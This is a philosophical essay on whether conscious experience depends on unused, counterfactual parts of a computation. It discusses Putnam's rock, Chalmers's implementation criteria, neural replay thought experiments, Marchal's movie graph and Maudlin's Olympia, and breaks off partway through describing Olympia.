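# Whether experience survives changes to a computation that leave its actual run the same

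## What can change in a computation while its actual run stays the same

According to computational theories of consciousness, a brain or machine has its experiences because of the computation it carries out. These theories raise the question of whether experience depends on parts of the computation that go unused. Suppose a computer runs a program that, if such a theory is true, gives it a toothache from 12:05 to 12:06. One instruction in the program applies only if a bell rings, and no bell rings in that minute. If an engineer had deleted the instruction at 12:04, the machine would have passed through the same states in the same order and produced the same outputs. Would it have had the same toothache?

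Removing the instruction produces a different program, and on a computational theory the toothache depends on the program. Anyone who says the toothache survives the removal must therefore explain which differences between programs matter to experience.

*Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as how a toothache feels or how red looks. A system has them if there is "something it is like" to be that system, a definition that *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) takes from Thomas Nagel's phrase. *Computationalism* is the view that running the right computation is sufficient for having a given experience. It is narrower than functionalism, which says only that mental states are roles in some organised system and leaves the kind of organisation open. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) traces a good deal of confusion in the literature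 to treating the two views as one. Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) states computationalism more precisely. On his version, if someone has had a toothache for five minutes, there must be a program, a starting memory state and a sequence of steps such that anything that goes through those steps under that program has a toothache while it does so.

A program in this sense amounts to a *machine table*. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape one square at a time. Its table specifies, for each combination of internal state and symbol, what the machine would write, where it would move and which state it would enter next. Many rows of a long table never apply on a given run, so they specify only what the machine would have done in other circumstances.

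*Implementation* is the relation between a physical system, such as a piece of silicon or brain tissue, and the abstract computation it carries out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* sets out the usual approach, which is to pair physical states with computational states and require that the physical transitions mirror the computational ones. Much of the difficulty comes from disagreement over how much this mirroring requires.

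The *actual run* of a system is what it does from a given starting state on the inputs it actually receives. Its *trace* is the sequence of internal states and outputs during that run. *Counterfactual structure* is what the system would have done if its inputs or internal states had been different. The *insensitivity claim* is that some changes to a computation that leave its actual run the same also leave the experience the same.

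### One circuit and four alterations

The word "some" in that claim leaves a lot of room, and a circuit of three logic gates is enough to show how much. It takes two inputs, a and b, each of which is 0 or 1:

- g1 = a AND b
- g2 = a OR b
- output = g2 AND NOT g1

The circuit outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. The example does not assume that three gates feel anything. It is useful because there are only four input combinations, so one can check every claim about what the circuit would have done. In the run with a = 1 and b = 0, g1 is 0, g2 is 1 and the output is 1.

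An engineer could replace the OR gate at g2 with a plain wire from a, to make a "shortcut circuit". Nothing changes on this run, because a is 1 and so g2 is still 1. Only the input (0,1) gives a different result, because g2 is now 0 there and the circuit outputs 0 when it should output 1.

A more drastic change fixes each gate at the value it had on the run, with g1 at 0, g2 at 1 and the output at 1. The trace is again the same, but this frozen circuit would hold those values whatever its inputs. Its output happens to be correct for (0,1) but is wrong for (0,0) and (1,1).

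In the original circuit, g1 acts as a veto on the output gate, but on the actual run g1 is 0, so there is no veto. If we rewire the output gate to copy g2 and ignore g1, the trace stays the same. But on the input (1,1), where the veto would force the original circuit to output 0, the rewired circuit outputs 1.

Finally, we can replace the gates with a lookup table that lists the correct output for each of the four inputs. Since g1 and g2 no longer exist, the output is the only part of the trace that remains.

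| Altered circuit | Same output on the run | Same trace | a still drives g2, and g2 the output | Right on all four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | yes | yes | yes | no, fails on (0,1) |
| Frozen | yes | yes | no | no, fails on (0,0) and (1,1) |
| No-veto | yes | yes | yes | no, fails on (1,1) |
| Lookup table | yes | no | no | yes |

### Four theses under one name

Each column gives its own version of the insensitivity claim, according to what a change has to keep in order to keep the experience.

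On the *output thesis*, producing the same outputs during the run is enough. All four altered circuits meet this condition, which is already a reason to doubt the thesis. A person who lies still for a minute with a toothache produces the same outputs as someone who lies still for a minute without one.

The *trace thesis* also requires the internal states. This excludes the lookup table but not the frozen circuit, in which no part causes the state of any other. Blackmon (2010), in *Minds and Material Composition*, draws the same distinction in brains between a *pattern* and a *spread* of activation. A pattern is just which neurons fire and when, whatever makes them fire. A spread requires that the neurons set one another off by passing signals. The bulbs of a theatre marquee show a pattern without a spread. On the trace thesis, experience needs only the pattern.

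On the *link thesis*, a change must keep both the trace and the causal links among the active parts. If the active parts are those at 1, these links run from a to g2 and from g2 to the output. The frozen circuit has lost both links, while the shortcut and no-veto circuits have kept them.

A complication arises if we test for causal links by flipping a single value and seeing what changes. In the original circuit, on the run with a = 1 and b = 0, flipping b makes no difference to g2, since a alone keeps it at 1. By this test, nothing in that run depended on the wire that the shortcut removes. The shortcut circuit passes every one-flip test that the original passes, and goes wrong only when both inputs differ from their actual values. By contrast, flipping g1 from 0 to 1 drops the original circuit's output to 0, so the output did depend on g1 being silent. Whether the no-veto circuit has kept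 all the causal links therefore depends on whether a part's silence can be among the causes of what happens. A defender of the link thesis has to decide whether it can, and can't do so by intuition about which parts are "idle", because the veto gate and the wire from b to g2 both look idle.

The *response thesis* ignores internal states and requires only the right output for every possible input. Only the lookup table meets this requirement. Maudlin dismisses the thesis in a sentence as behaviourism, the doctrine that behaviour and dispositions to behave settle all the facts about a mind. Ma and Kanai (2026) make the same point in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. They argue that a lookup table and a network with feedback can produce the same outputs but differ radically inside, so matching outputs are not enough if consciousness depends on what is inside. *Intrinsic Computational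 Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), however, describes a position on which a large enough table, or an "unfolded" network without the original's loops, counts as equivalent to the original when its complete profile at the boundary is identical.

These theses can't all be ranked by strength. The output thesis is the strongest and implies the rest, since any change that keeps the trace, or keeps every response, also keeps the output on the run. The trace thesis implies the link thesis. But the trace thesis and the response thesis are independent, because the frozen circuit keeps the trace without keeping every response, and the lookup table keeps every response without keeping the trace. So someone can be sure that deleting the bell instruction made no difference to the toothache and still have no view about a frozen brain or a lookup table.

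### Experience as something that happens

The case for insensitivity starts from what an experience seems to be. Maudlin observes that experiences occur at particular times. Sam has a toothache at 12:05, and Sheila spends five minutes wondering about Fermat's last theorem. He argues that a pain is complete in the event of someone's feeling it, so nothing that would have happened on some other occasion has to be added to make it a pain. In this respect a toothache seems unlike solubility, which is a matter of what a thing would do. A sugar lump can be soluble all year without ever going near water.

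Maudlin infers from this what he calls the *supervenience thesis*, that the physical activity in a system at a time determines what the system experiences at that time. It implies that two systems with exactly the same activity over a period have the same experiences over that period, if they have any. He offers some evidence, namely that stimulating particular areas of the brain immediately produces pains and visual experiences, and that recordings of the brain's electrical activity correlate with types of mental activity.

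The evidence falls short of the principle because it shows only that experience changes when activity changes. Neither the stimulation nor the recordings tested whether experience stays the same when activity stays the same and something else about the system changes. The thesis draws its appeal more from the difficulty of seeing how it could be false than from this evidence. If a part sends no signal and affects nothing during the minute of the toothache, it is hard to see how its absence could change the toothache.

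Maudlin's claim is also narrow. It concerns an inert object that has no causal or physical interaction with the system, and it holds that placing such an object nearby, or taking it away, should neither create nor destroy an experience. Removing the veto gate means cutting its connection to the output gate and then carrying it away. Maudlin's principle plainly covers carrying it away. Whether it covers the cutting is less clear, because in an electronic circuit a wire at 0 is at some definite low voltage, and the gate at the far end responds to a low voltage as well as to a high one. Maudlin's own machine, Olympia, whose unused parts never move, is an attempt to build a case in which this sort of doubt does not arise.

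### Putnam's rock

A computationalist who thinks only the actual run matters to experience could most simply say that only the actual run matters to computation too. Hilary Putnam's argument in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) shows a drawback of this view. Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) reconstructs the argument in detail.

A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Suppose one alternates between two states, A and B, so that in seven steps it goes ABABABA. Putnam assumes that an ordinary object, such as a rock, is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because electromagnetic and gravitational signals from natural clocks keep reaching it. We can split the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals and call the collection of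 total states the rock passes through in the first minute s1, the collection for the second s2, and so on up to s7. Since the rock never repeats a state, the collections do not overlap. We can then define two broader physical states. The rock is "odd" when it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and "even" when it is in s2, s4 or s6. Over the seven minutes it alternates between odd and even, starting with odd. If we pair odd with A and even with B, the rock has gone through the automaton's states in the right order.

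The same method works for any automaton without inputs. One writes down the states the automaton would go through, then groups the rock's states to match. The run of the three-gate circuit can be matched the same way. The rock's first minute stands for inputs 1 and 0, the second for g1 = 0 and g2 = 1, and the third for output 1. The same three minutes, grouped differently, become a run of some other circuit.

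If matching a trace were enough for running a computation, and running the right computation were enough for a toothache, the rock would have a toothache and every other experience that has a corresponding computation. Putnam concluded that computational functionalism cannot be the foundation of a theory of mind. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still uses a version of the argument against machine consciousness, on the ground that a theory that cannot distinguish conscious systems from rocks fails to explain consciousness. But according to *Computation in Context* (2024), few philosophers now accept that computational descriptions are trivial, and the most popular response is to add a further constraint on implementation.

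### What Chalmers adds

Chalmers requires the transitions to hold as laws: if the system were in the state paired with A, however it got there, this would cause it to go into the state paired with B. It is not enough that the rock happened to be even after it was odd.

The rock would not reliably repeat even the transitions it actually made, because it is open to every outside influence. A slightly different gust or temperature could have put it in a different state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a rock warming in the morning sun passes through the temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. We can label these 0, 1, 0, 1 and read the rock as a gate that keeps inverting its own output. But if the rock is at T in the evening, it may not go to T+1.

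Putnam's construction also fails on the transitions that the run never makes, and this failure matters more for the present question. An automaton's table may include rules for states C, D and E that the run never visits, and the construction pairs nothing in the rock with those states. Chalmers says it reproduces a trace of the automaton, and an automaton is more than one of its traces. Ma and Kanai similarly say that a single trajectory is compatible with many computational descriptions, while a real mechanism is an organised space of possible trajectories.

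Chalmers then answers his own objection. He considers a system with a clock, which is any part that reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a dial, which is any part that stays in whatever position it is put in. When the dial is at 1, the clock's states are paired with the states of the actual run. Setting the dial to 2 would put the whole system through new physical states, which can be paired with a part of the table that the run left out, and further dial positions can cover the rest. All the "would" conditionals then hold. Since most physical systems contain parts that can serve as a clock and a dial, almost everything still implements every automaton without inputs.

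Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs were the wrong model of a mind, since each of their states has only one possible successor. In an automaton with inputs, the same state must lead to different successors depending on the input. The clock and dial can't implement this because they respond identically to every input. But adding inputs does not quite solve the problem. If a device that only outputs 0 is given a recorder that enters a distinct state for every possible sequence of inputs, it implements an automaton that tests each number for primality and then outputs 0 whatever the result. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive, but thinks it is probably unavoidable for this class of automata.

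Chalmers prefers a remedy he calls a combinatorial-state automaton. Its total state is a list of separate values, and its rules specify how each value depends on the previous values and the inputs. A physical system implements one only if it has a distinct region for each value and the regions affect one another as the rules require, for every combination of values and not only for those that occur. In practice this excludes rocks, because in a fake implementation each part must record everything that every part has ever done. With three parts, the fake triples in size at every step, growing by a factor of about 5 × 10^47 in a hundred steps. Chalmers admits that the logical possibility of so large a fake is a flaw in the definition. More recent work suggests that the pairing of physical with computational states also needs constraints. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*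 (2025) reports that, under minimal conditions, every neural network implements every algorithm if the pairing is wholly unconstrained, even on a causal account of implementation.

By Chalmers's standard, none of the four altered versions of the three-gate circuit implements the original computation. The lookup table has no regions for g1 and g2. The frozen circuit has those regions, but their states don't depend on one another. In the no-veto circuit, the output doesn't depend on g1. The shortcut circuit differs from the original in only one line of one gate's rule, the line for a = 0 and b = 1. By the same standard, the machine in the original example that lacked the bell instruction was running a different computation throughout the minute in which no bell rang.

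The features that keep rocks from computing concern what a system would do in other circumstances, but an experience seems to consist in what the system actually does. Campero and colleagues include this mismatch among fourteen objections to consciousness in digital machines, on the grounds that computation is "counterfactually loaded" and consciousness is not. In a 1996 note on Maudlin, Chalmers asks whether blocking a connection in a currently static part of a system could really change or remove its experience. He grants that Maudlin's question is interesting but leaves it for separate treatment. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) uses this mismatch against computationalism. Bishop gives up Putnam's claim that every open system implements every automaton and defends only the weaker claim that every open system implements the trace of an automaton on a given input. The weaker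 claim is all the critic needs if experience depends on the trace. In *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, Bartlett (2012) argues that computationalists face a dilemma. If they drop the counterfactual requirement, they face panpsychism, and if they keep it, they face a conflict with the thought that experience depends on physical activity.

A computationalist can consistently answer yes about the bell. On this view, the right computation is enough for the toothache, and more than one computation may be right. The shortcut circuit no longer computes what the original did, but it still computes a function (its output is 1 when a is 1 and b is 0, and otherwise 0), and a computationalist can hold that the difference does not affect the experience. The same goes for the no-veto circuit, which computes a OR b. This reply gets harder to give as more of the structure is removed. In the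 frozen circuit, no value depends on any other, so someone who says the experience would survive even there is no longer explaining it by the computation.

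## The replayed brain: the same activity with its internal causes cut

In the frozen circuit, every gate kept the value it had in the original run, but no gate set the value of any other. A device could in principle do the same to a brain by replaying a recording of its activity. The device would make each neuron fire exactly when it fired before, with no influence from the other neurons. On the trace thesis, the person would have the same experience again.

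### Zuboff's scattered brain

In his short story *The Story of a Brain* (1981), Zuboff takes a brain apart in small steps. A young man's body is rotting away, so his scientist friends move his brain to a nutrient bath and attach a machine that can produce any pattern of firing in it. They all accept a "neural theory of experience", on which the state of a man's nervous system determines whether he has an experience and what it is like. When they produce the firing that looking through a hole in a frozen pond would have caused, they conclude that he experiences seeing into the pond.

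A drunken watchman splits the brain into its two hemispheres. The friends plan to join each severed neuron to its old partner with a wire. A colleague, Cassander, worries that a whole-brain experience may require the hemispheres to be next to each other, but he gets little sympathy. The friends drop the plan because impulses would take slightly longer to cross by wire than they did in the intact brain, which would disturb the timing. Radio signals would have the same problem.

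To solve this, the friends stop sending impulses between the hemispheres. They fit the cut face of each one with an "impulse cartridge", programmed in advance to deliver the impulses that the other hemisphere would have sent. The timing is now perfect, but nothing in one hemisphere causes anything in the other. The friends can therefore keep the halves in laboratories on opposite sides of town, and they soon see no reason to run both on the same day. Over the next thousand years their successors divide the brain further, until every neuron has its own bath, cartridge and attendant. The attendants keep the original order and timing of the firings, although the friends had already stopped synchronising the hemispheres and nobody has an argument for starting again.

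The first of two attendants called Spoilar reasons that if he can replace a worn-out neuron with another of the same type, then one neuron can also stand in for another across the room. A single neuron of each type, firing once, would then provide everything any experience needs, and such neurons are already firing in every living head. The second Spoilar notices that his neuron can belong to two patterns at once, and that the attendants' own heads already contain all the firings a scheduled experience calls for. If so little is enough, people could have had all the experiences that led them to believe in brains even if no such brains existed. The neural theory therefore undermines itself unless some of Cassander's conditions are true, and Zuboff leaves open which.

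The friends defend each step by arguing that nothing in a hemisphere registers whether an impulse came from the other hemisphere or from a cartridge, and that a mouth connected to the brain would report the same experience. The report is poor evidence, because the machine drives the neurons that would move the mouth. The first argument proves too much, because no neuron registers what the rest of the brain is doing beyond the impulses that reach it. If differences that no neuron registers can't matter, then it can't matter whether the rest of the brain is firing at all, as the first Spoilar discovers.

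### Recording and replaying a whole brain

In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, a 2022 essay in *PLOS Biology*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum retell the story using existing laboratory techniques. A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while instruments record every action potential (the brief voltage spike with which a neuron signals) in her brain. The experimenters then attach a voltage clamp to every neuron. Each clamp injects whatever current is needed to hold its neuron at the recorded voltage, moment by moment.

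Researchers have replayed a spike in a single squid nerve terminal, and the next cell responded almost exactly as it had to the natural spike. Replaying the activity of a whole human brain would be far harder, because the brain has about 86 billion neurons and the largest electrode array that Gidon and colleagues could cite had 65,536 channels.

The thought experiment starts from the hypothesis that action potentials cause consciousness. The brain is then altered in stages while its firing stays the same, and the question at each stage is whether the participant still sees green. Since the replay also drives her motor neurons, she presses the button whether or not she sees anything.

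| Stage | Change to the brain | What someone who first answers "no" here has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Clamps force every neuron to repeat its recorded firing | Why the same firing came with an experience the first time |
| Disconnection | Light blocks the receptors at every synapse | Why synapses matter when they no longer affect any firing |
| Cutting | A surgeon cuts the visual cortex free but leaves it in place | Why a scalpel matters when blocking every synapse did not |
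| Removal | The surgeon moves the visual cortex away | Why distance matters |

Someone who answers "yes" at every stage has no reason to object to further cuts, and ends up accepting that a brain of scattered neurons is conscious. Answering "no" at any stage means giving up the hypothesis. Adding calcium levels or neurotransmitter release to the conditions for consciousness doesn't avoid this problem, since the experimenters could in principle record and replay those too.

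Gidon and colleagues then look for the stage at which each theory of consciousness implies a "no". If consciousness depends on the brain's electromagnetic field, moving the visual cortex away may change consciousness, because it changes the field. Integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with a system's integrated cause-effect structure, implies that the participant loses consciousness at the first replay. The researchers find nothing in most other theories that rules out a "yes". These include recurrent processing theory, which requires feedback between areas of the cortex, and global workspace theory, according to which a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Supporters of these theories could add the requirement that the neurons cause one another to fire, but Gidon and colleagues ask whether this would be an ad hoc way to avoid the conclusion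 that scattered brains are conscious.

The charge has some force against a theory that requires only that certain neurons fire, but less against global workspace theory. This is because an area broadcasts a signal only if other areas receive and respond to it, and in a disconnected brain no area responds to any other. The replay reproduces the firing that broadcasting normally causes, without the broadcasting. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *How much can we change the causality of the brain and keep consciousness?* (2022), a reply to the preprint, also denies that the experiment challenges the major theories.

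In favour of experience surviving the replay, Gidon and colleagues compare the brain with the heart. If we replayed the activity of every muscle cell in a heart, it would pump blood, even though no cell was triggering its neighbours, and they ask why consciousness should be different. One answer is that pumping is an effect on the blood, and anything that makes the heart contract in the same way will produce it. Choosing a chess move is different, because a motor that replayed a player's arm movements would put the same piece on the same square without anyone choosing the move. So the comparison only helps if experience is something that firing produces, as contractions produce a flow of blood. If experience consists in what neurons do to one another, the replay leaves it out.

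Whether replay preserves experience matters for visual prostheses and animal research. Blind patients can see shapes through electrodes implanted in the visual cortex. If replay removes experience, adding electrodes could at some point make a patient's vision worse, because the stimulated neurons would no longer affect one another. Researchers could also study the firing patterns of agony by replaying them in an animal, which would feel nothing if replay removes experience but would feel the agony if replay preserves it.

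### A clamp that does nothing

*Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), by the same team, simulates five neurons and two input nodes. Green light switches on both nodes, and all five neurons fire. Red or blue light switches on only one node, and only one neuron fires. The team recorded the response to green and replayed it in two ways. A *feedforward* replay overwrites each neuron's voltage regardless of what the neuron is doing. A *feedback* replay, which is how a laboratory voltage clamp works, compares each neuron's voltage with the recorded one and injects current only to correct a difference.

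When the team replayed the green recording under red light, the clamp gave one neuron the input that the missing node would have supplied. It injected nothing into the neuron already getting its input from the light. Under green light, the clamp injected nothing, and the neurons drove one another just as they would have with it switched off. But if the light had been red, the clamp would have forced the green pattern on them. The team calls such a device a "counterfactual eraser".

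A feedback clamp in a brain with working synapses would leave much of the cause and effect between neurons in place, because the neurons would still excite one another and the clamp would only make up the shortfall. The first replay in the 2022 stages would therefore fail to remove all of it, though that was its purpose. It would disappear completely only at the second stage, when the synapses stop working and the clamp has to supply everything.

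*Does neural computation feel like something?* uses the idle clamp to argue against computationalism. A system that can follow only one sequence, whatever its input, no longer runs the original computation. A computationalist therefore has to accept that a device can change or end an experience while doing nothing. The team had concluded differently in 2022, when they thought functionalist theories gave no clear reason to expect a loss of consciousness under replay.

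A computationalist could reply that the clamp is outside the computation. The team answers that it must be inside, because it stops the participant's brain from reaching the states that a red light would otherwise cause. But glasses that turn all light green before it reaches the eye would do the same, and the team agrees that the glasses don't change the computation. A better test is to interfere with a single neuron. Its neighbours respond if the participant is wearing the glasses, but the clamp holds them to the recording.

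### Projecting a film onto a machine

Bruno Marchal published a machine version of the replay in French in 1988. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (Standish, 2018) sets out its steps. The nodes of an artificial brain sit in a glass plate and signal to one another with light, so a camera can film the whole run. Marchal cuts some of the links and projects the film back onto the plate, where it excites the nodes that the missing signals would have excited. The plate goes through the same states as before. Since the plate now has no effect, he removes it and keeps the film. The light shining through the film then has no causal role either, so he switches it off, which leaves a strip of film moving through a projector. Motion is relative, so a stationary strip with an observer moving past it should be equivalent. If physical activity is enough for experience, the stationary film would then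 be conscious only when someone moves past it.

Marchal concludes that computationalism is incompatible with the view that consciousness depends on physical activity. He keeps computationalism and holds that fundamental matter plays no part in explaining what we experience.

Someone who accepts the trace thesis can still deny that experience survives the removal of the plate. The nodes in the plate go through the recorded states, whatever is driving them. Once the plate is gone, nothing goes through those states, and the film only depicts them.

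Standish instead argues that the experience belongs only to the brain's original run. The film exists only because of that run, and showing it doesn't create the experience again at a new time and place. This avoids the conclusion that the film is conscious, but it is hard to reconcile with Maudlin's supervenience thesis, which ties an experience to the activity going on at the time. Standish still thinks that computationalism conflicts with the view that experience depends on physical activity, unless we live in a multiverse, where the alternatives that never occur in one universe do occur in others. In that case, he argues, the laws of physics would follow from the properties of computation.

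Muhlestein (2013), in *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, uses Marchal's projector but leaves all the links in place. His subject is Woody, a complete emulation of a human brain that runs on a grid of cells following the rules of Conway's Game of Life. In these rules, the number of lit neighbours determines whether a cell will be on or off at the next step. Each cell has a lamp, detectors for the lamps of its eight neighbours, and a logic unit that computes its next state. The experimenters ask Woody whether he is conscious and whether he smells anything, and feed in the signals for a rose. He says he is conscious and smells a lovely rose. They film the lamps during this run, then reset the grid and run it again on the same inputs while projecting the film onto it in exact alignment.

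Every logic unit still computes its next state from the light it receives, and the result is the same as before. But a cell can no longer signal "off" where the film is bright, because the projector's light still reaches its neighbours. With different inputs, the computation would soon break down. Muhlestein keeps the total brightness the same by having the lamp and the projector each supply half the usual light, with either half enough to trigger a detector.

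Muhlestein then adds a device that switches off the projector if the inputs change, so the system as a whole can now respond correctly to any input. If experience requires this ability, Woody's experience should come back, although nothing in the grid has changed. The experimenters could instead promise to switch off the projector before changing the inputs, and Woody's degree of consciousness would then depend on how reliably they keep that promise. Muhlestein thinks that dropping the requirement would mean granting consciousness to far too many things, including Putnam's rock, so he rejects computationalism instead. If computationalism is false, the emulation need never have been conscious, and there may have been no experience for the projector to remove.

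The link thesis offers a middle position between these options. Woody's cells still send light to one another and respond to it, and nothing in the rock corresponds to that. But one of Muhlestein's variations is a problem for this view too. He cuts the power to some of the cells and lets the film light them, so they send the right signals but respond to nothing. An experimenter could do this to one cell after another and turn a working computer into a cinema screen without ever changing the pattern of lights.

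### Reading some states from a cache

*Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* raises the same problem for a simulated mind, which is whether playing back its whole recorded trajectory differs from computing it. A computer can also mix the two. Suppose it has stored every state from an earlier run. At each step of a second run, it randomly either calculates the next state from the current one or reads it from the cache, and the trace is the same either way.

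Let p be the chance of reading from the cache at each step. Between readings, the computer calculates an average of (1 − p)/p steps. That is 99 steps if p is 0.01, one step if p is 0.5, and about a hundredth of a step if p is 0.99. No value of p marks the point where a computation turns into a recording.

If experience occurs only during the calculated steps, a simulated person's toothache could stop and start many times a second. The person would never notice, because the cached states include memories of an unbroken toothache. Or the toothache might grow fainter as p rises, but the person would go on describing it in the same words. We couldn't tell which of these is right from what the person says, because those reports are part of the trace.

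Whether each state still depends on the one before also depends on how the cache is indexed. Reading from memory doesn't by itself break that dependence, since every ordinary computer reads its current state from memory at each step. If the cache is indexed by step number, the computer reads out state 51 after step 50, whatever happened at step 50, so nothing in the current run affects what comes next. But programmers often index a cache by content, so that the computer looks up its current state and finds the successor it calculated last time. If the state at step 50 had been different, the computer would have found a different entry, or found none and calculated the successor. Such a computer could read its entire run from the cache, and each state would still depend on the one before.

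### Maudlin's reply to Zuboff

Maudlin responds to the scattered-brain case in a footnote. In the intact brain, an impulse from neuron A set off neuron B, so B would not have fired if A had not. With the cartridges, B fires whatever A does, so the neurons no longer run the same program. He adds that a neuron's place in a pattern depends on its causal role. If a surgeon swapped two neurons in someone's brain, the old pattern would recur only if each took over the other's role and fired when the other used to fire. Scattered neurons have no roles, so on his view they have no "patterns of activity" to repeat. He thinks the case may even support computationalism, since computational structure is among the things scattering destroys.

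A computationalist can give this reply. Someone who thinks that only present activity matters, as Maudlin does when he argues against computationalism, will find it harder to give, because what B would have done if A had not fired isn't part of that activity. While the idle clamp is switched on, B would have fired even without A, so by the footnote's test the pattern is gone. But A's impulse still travels to B and sets it off, exactly as it would with the clamp switched off. If only present activity matters, the experience must be the same in both cases, so the footnote's test can't be what rules out the scattered brain.

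Another reply is that the passage of an impulse from A to B is itself something that happens at the time, and scattering the neurons removes it. Each neuron fires as before, but the activity of the whole is different. Maudlin comes close to saying this. He thinks the physical basis of a pain must have some unity, "presumably a causal connectedness", and ends the footnote by requiring active causal connections between the parts of the brain. This reply implies that the experience survives the idle clamp but not the cartridges.

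But it also weakens one of his own examples. Maudlin imagines researchers who record every neuron in a brain during two periods and find that the firing matches exactly. He says they should surely infer that the person was in the same conscious state both times. If the second recording came from a replayed brain with its synapses blocked, the firing would still match. The researchers would also need to know what made the neurons fire, which a record of the firing doesn't show.

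## Maudlin's Olympia: a machine whose unused parts never move

In a replay of a brain's activity, a cartridge or projector does work that neurons or logic units originally did. Someone who thinks the experience stops can therefore usually point to something that happened in the original run but not in the replay. Maudlin designed a machine, Olympia, to rule out this reply. An engineer can alter Olympia so that it no longer runs its program, yet every part that moved during the original run still moves in exactly the same way.

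The name comes from E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*, in which a student falls in love with Olympia, who turns out to be an automaton. Maudlin builds his Olympia from an ordinary computer, which he names Klara after the student's fiancée.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Maudlin writes π for a program and τ for the starting contents of a Turing machine's tape. He attributes two claims to anyone who holds a computational theory of consciousness, and adds the supervenience thesis as a third:

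- *Sufficiency condition*: for each type of experience, there is a run of some program π on some tape τ that gives the experience to any machine that carries it out.
- *Necessity condition*: a physical system can have the experience only if we can describe it as a Turing machine performing some nontrivial computation.
- *Supervenience thesis*: the same physical activity means the same experience, if any.

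The necessity condition rules out experience only in systems with no interesting computational structure. It doesn't require a system to run π, or any other particular program. Maudlin includes the condition because if a system without such structure could have a toothache, computation would not be essential to toothaches.

Maudlin gives no weight to the intuition that some materials are too strange to feel anything. Critics of machine consciousness often describe a computer made of windmills and old beer cans and expect the reader to find it absurd that it could be in pain. Maudlin finds it incomprehensible how pulses of water in pipes could produce a toothache, but no more incomprehensible than how impulses along neurons produce one. He treats slowness the same way. A machine might go through one step every thousand years, spend 999 of those years in scattered pieces, and still be running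 its program. He finds this odd but sees no way to turn the oddness into an objection.

Maudlin asks instead how little physical activity a machine needs to run π on τ. He requires every change of state to be a physical activity. Otherwise, we could say that a rock on a table is in one state from 12:00 to 12:01 and in another from 12:01 to 12:02, and it would "change state" without doing anything. Each location on the tape must also be a distinct physical thing whose own condition determines what it stores, and the machine's state must be defined without reference to the tape's. These rules already exclude much of what made Putnam's rock so easy to interpret as a computer.

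### Klara's tape

Klara is a computer that runs π. Maudlin pictures it as clockwork, perhaps as big as the solar system, although any other kind of computer would do. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each storing a 1 if it is full and a 0 if it is empty. Klara reads a trough by lowering a float into it, and writes to it by filling it or opening a drain.

A program that adds 1 to a binary number is enough to show how the machine works, since nobody knows a program for an experience such as a toothache. Suppose three troughs stand for the fours, twos and ones. Klara starts at the ones trough. If a trough is full, Klara empties it and moves to the next larger one. If it is empty, Klara fills it and stops. This is the same as carrying the one in school arithmetic. When the troughs hold the number 3, the ones and twos are full and the fours is empty. Klara empties the ones, empties the twos,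 fills the fours and stops, which leaves 4.

Maudlin first moves the troughs into the order in which this run visits them, which in the example is ones, twos, fours. Klara gets a map of the new positions, so the program is unaffected. If a run returns to a trough, he puts a second trough at the later place in the row and joins the two with a pipe, so that they always have the same water level and count as a single location on the tape. *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind* (Scurfield, 2005) gives an example in which a run visits locations 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3. The rearranged row has six places. One pipe joins the second to the fourth, and another joins the third to the fifth.

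Klara may still do long calculations to work out where to go next, but on this run the answer is always "one place to the right".

### The armature

If the whole run is one pass from left to right, a much simpler device can make the same changes to the troughs. Maudlin's device is an armature, a moving arm that carries a running hose along the row. At each trough that Klara would have emptied, a rod sticks up from the drain plug, and the armature hits the rod and opens the plug as it passes. The hose fills each trough that Klara would have filled, and a barrier blocks the water everywhere else.

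For the run that starts with 3, the ones and twos troughs have rods and the fours trough is open to the hose. The armature passes over them and leaves 4, as Klara did. It also occupies three positions in turn, which might seem to be Klara's three steps.

But nothing the armature does depends on how much water is in the troughs. If the tape had started with 0, 1 or 6, the armature would still have emptied the first two troughs and filled the third, leaving 4. Klara computes n + 1, but the armature computes at most a *constant function*, one that gives the same answer for every input. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, objects in a note that the hose responds to what is in its path, since it knocks out a stopper where there is one and fills a tank that has no shield. However, the stoppers and shields are not data, because whoever built the device put them there in advance to suit one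 run, and they would be in the same places if the water levels were different.

A constant function produced in this way is as trivial as a computation can be, so by the necessity condition the armature alone has no experience. Maudlin allows that, for all he knows, suitably built troughs and hoses could have toothaches. His stated premise is only that a computationalist can't attribute one to this arrangement, because it processes no information. Readers sometimes take this step for an appeal to intuition. Standish thinks the argument rests on an unstated assumption that Olympia is too simple to be conscious, and Scurfield writes that the armature's movement doesn't seem complex enough.

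### Floats, chains and spare copies

The armature does everything to the tape that π requires on this run, but it would not respond correctly to any other tape. To fix this, Maudlin adds parts that would operate only if the tape were different.

Each trough has its own float, and a latch holds the float at the height the water will have when the armature arrives on the normal run. In the example, the latches hold up the floats for the ones and twos and hold down the float for the fours. The latches are needed because the water level in a trough piped to another can change before the armature reaches it. When the armature arrives, it releases the latch, which catches again before the armature changes the water level. On the normal run, each float is already at the right height, so it doesn't move.

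Maudlin then adds a copy of Klara at each trough, stopped at the step where Klara would have been working on that trough. A block of wood between the copy's main gears holds it there, and the gear teeth need not touch. If the float rises or falls, a chain from the float pulls out the block and the copy takes over, while a return chain stops the armature. If the armature reaches the end of the row, one more copy starts and runs the rest of the program. A run that visits locations 0 to N therefore needs N + 2 copies. The three troughs need four, although the last has nothing to do because the sum is finished.

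The complete machine now gets the right answer from any starting number:

| Starting number | Armature alone leaves | Complete machine leaves | What the floats do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | none of them moves |
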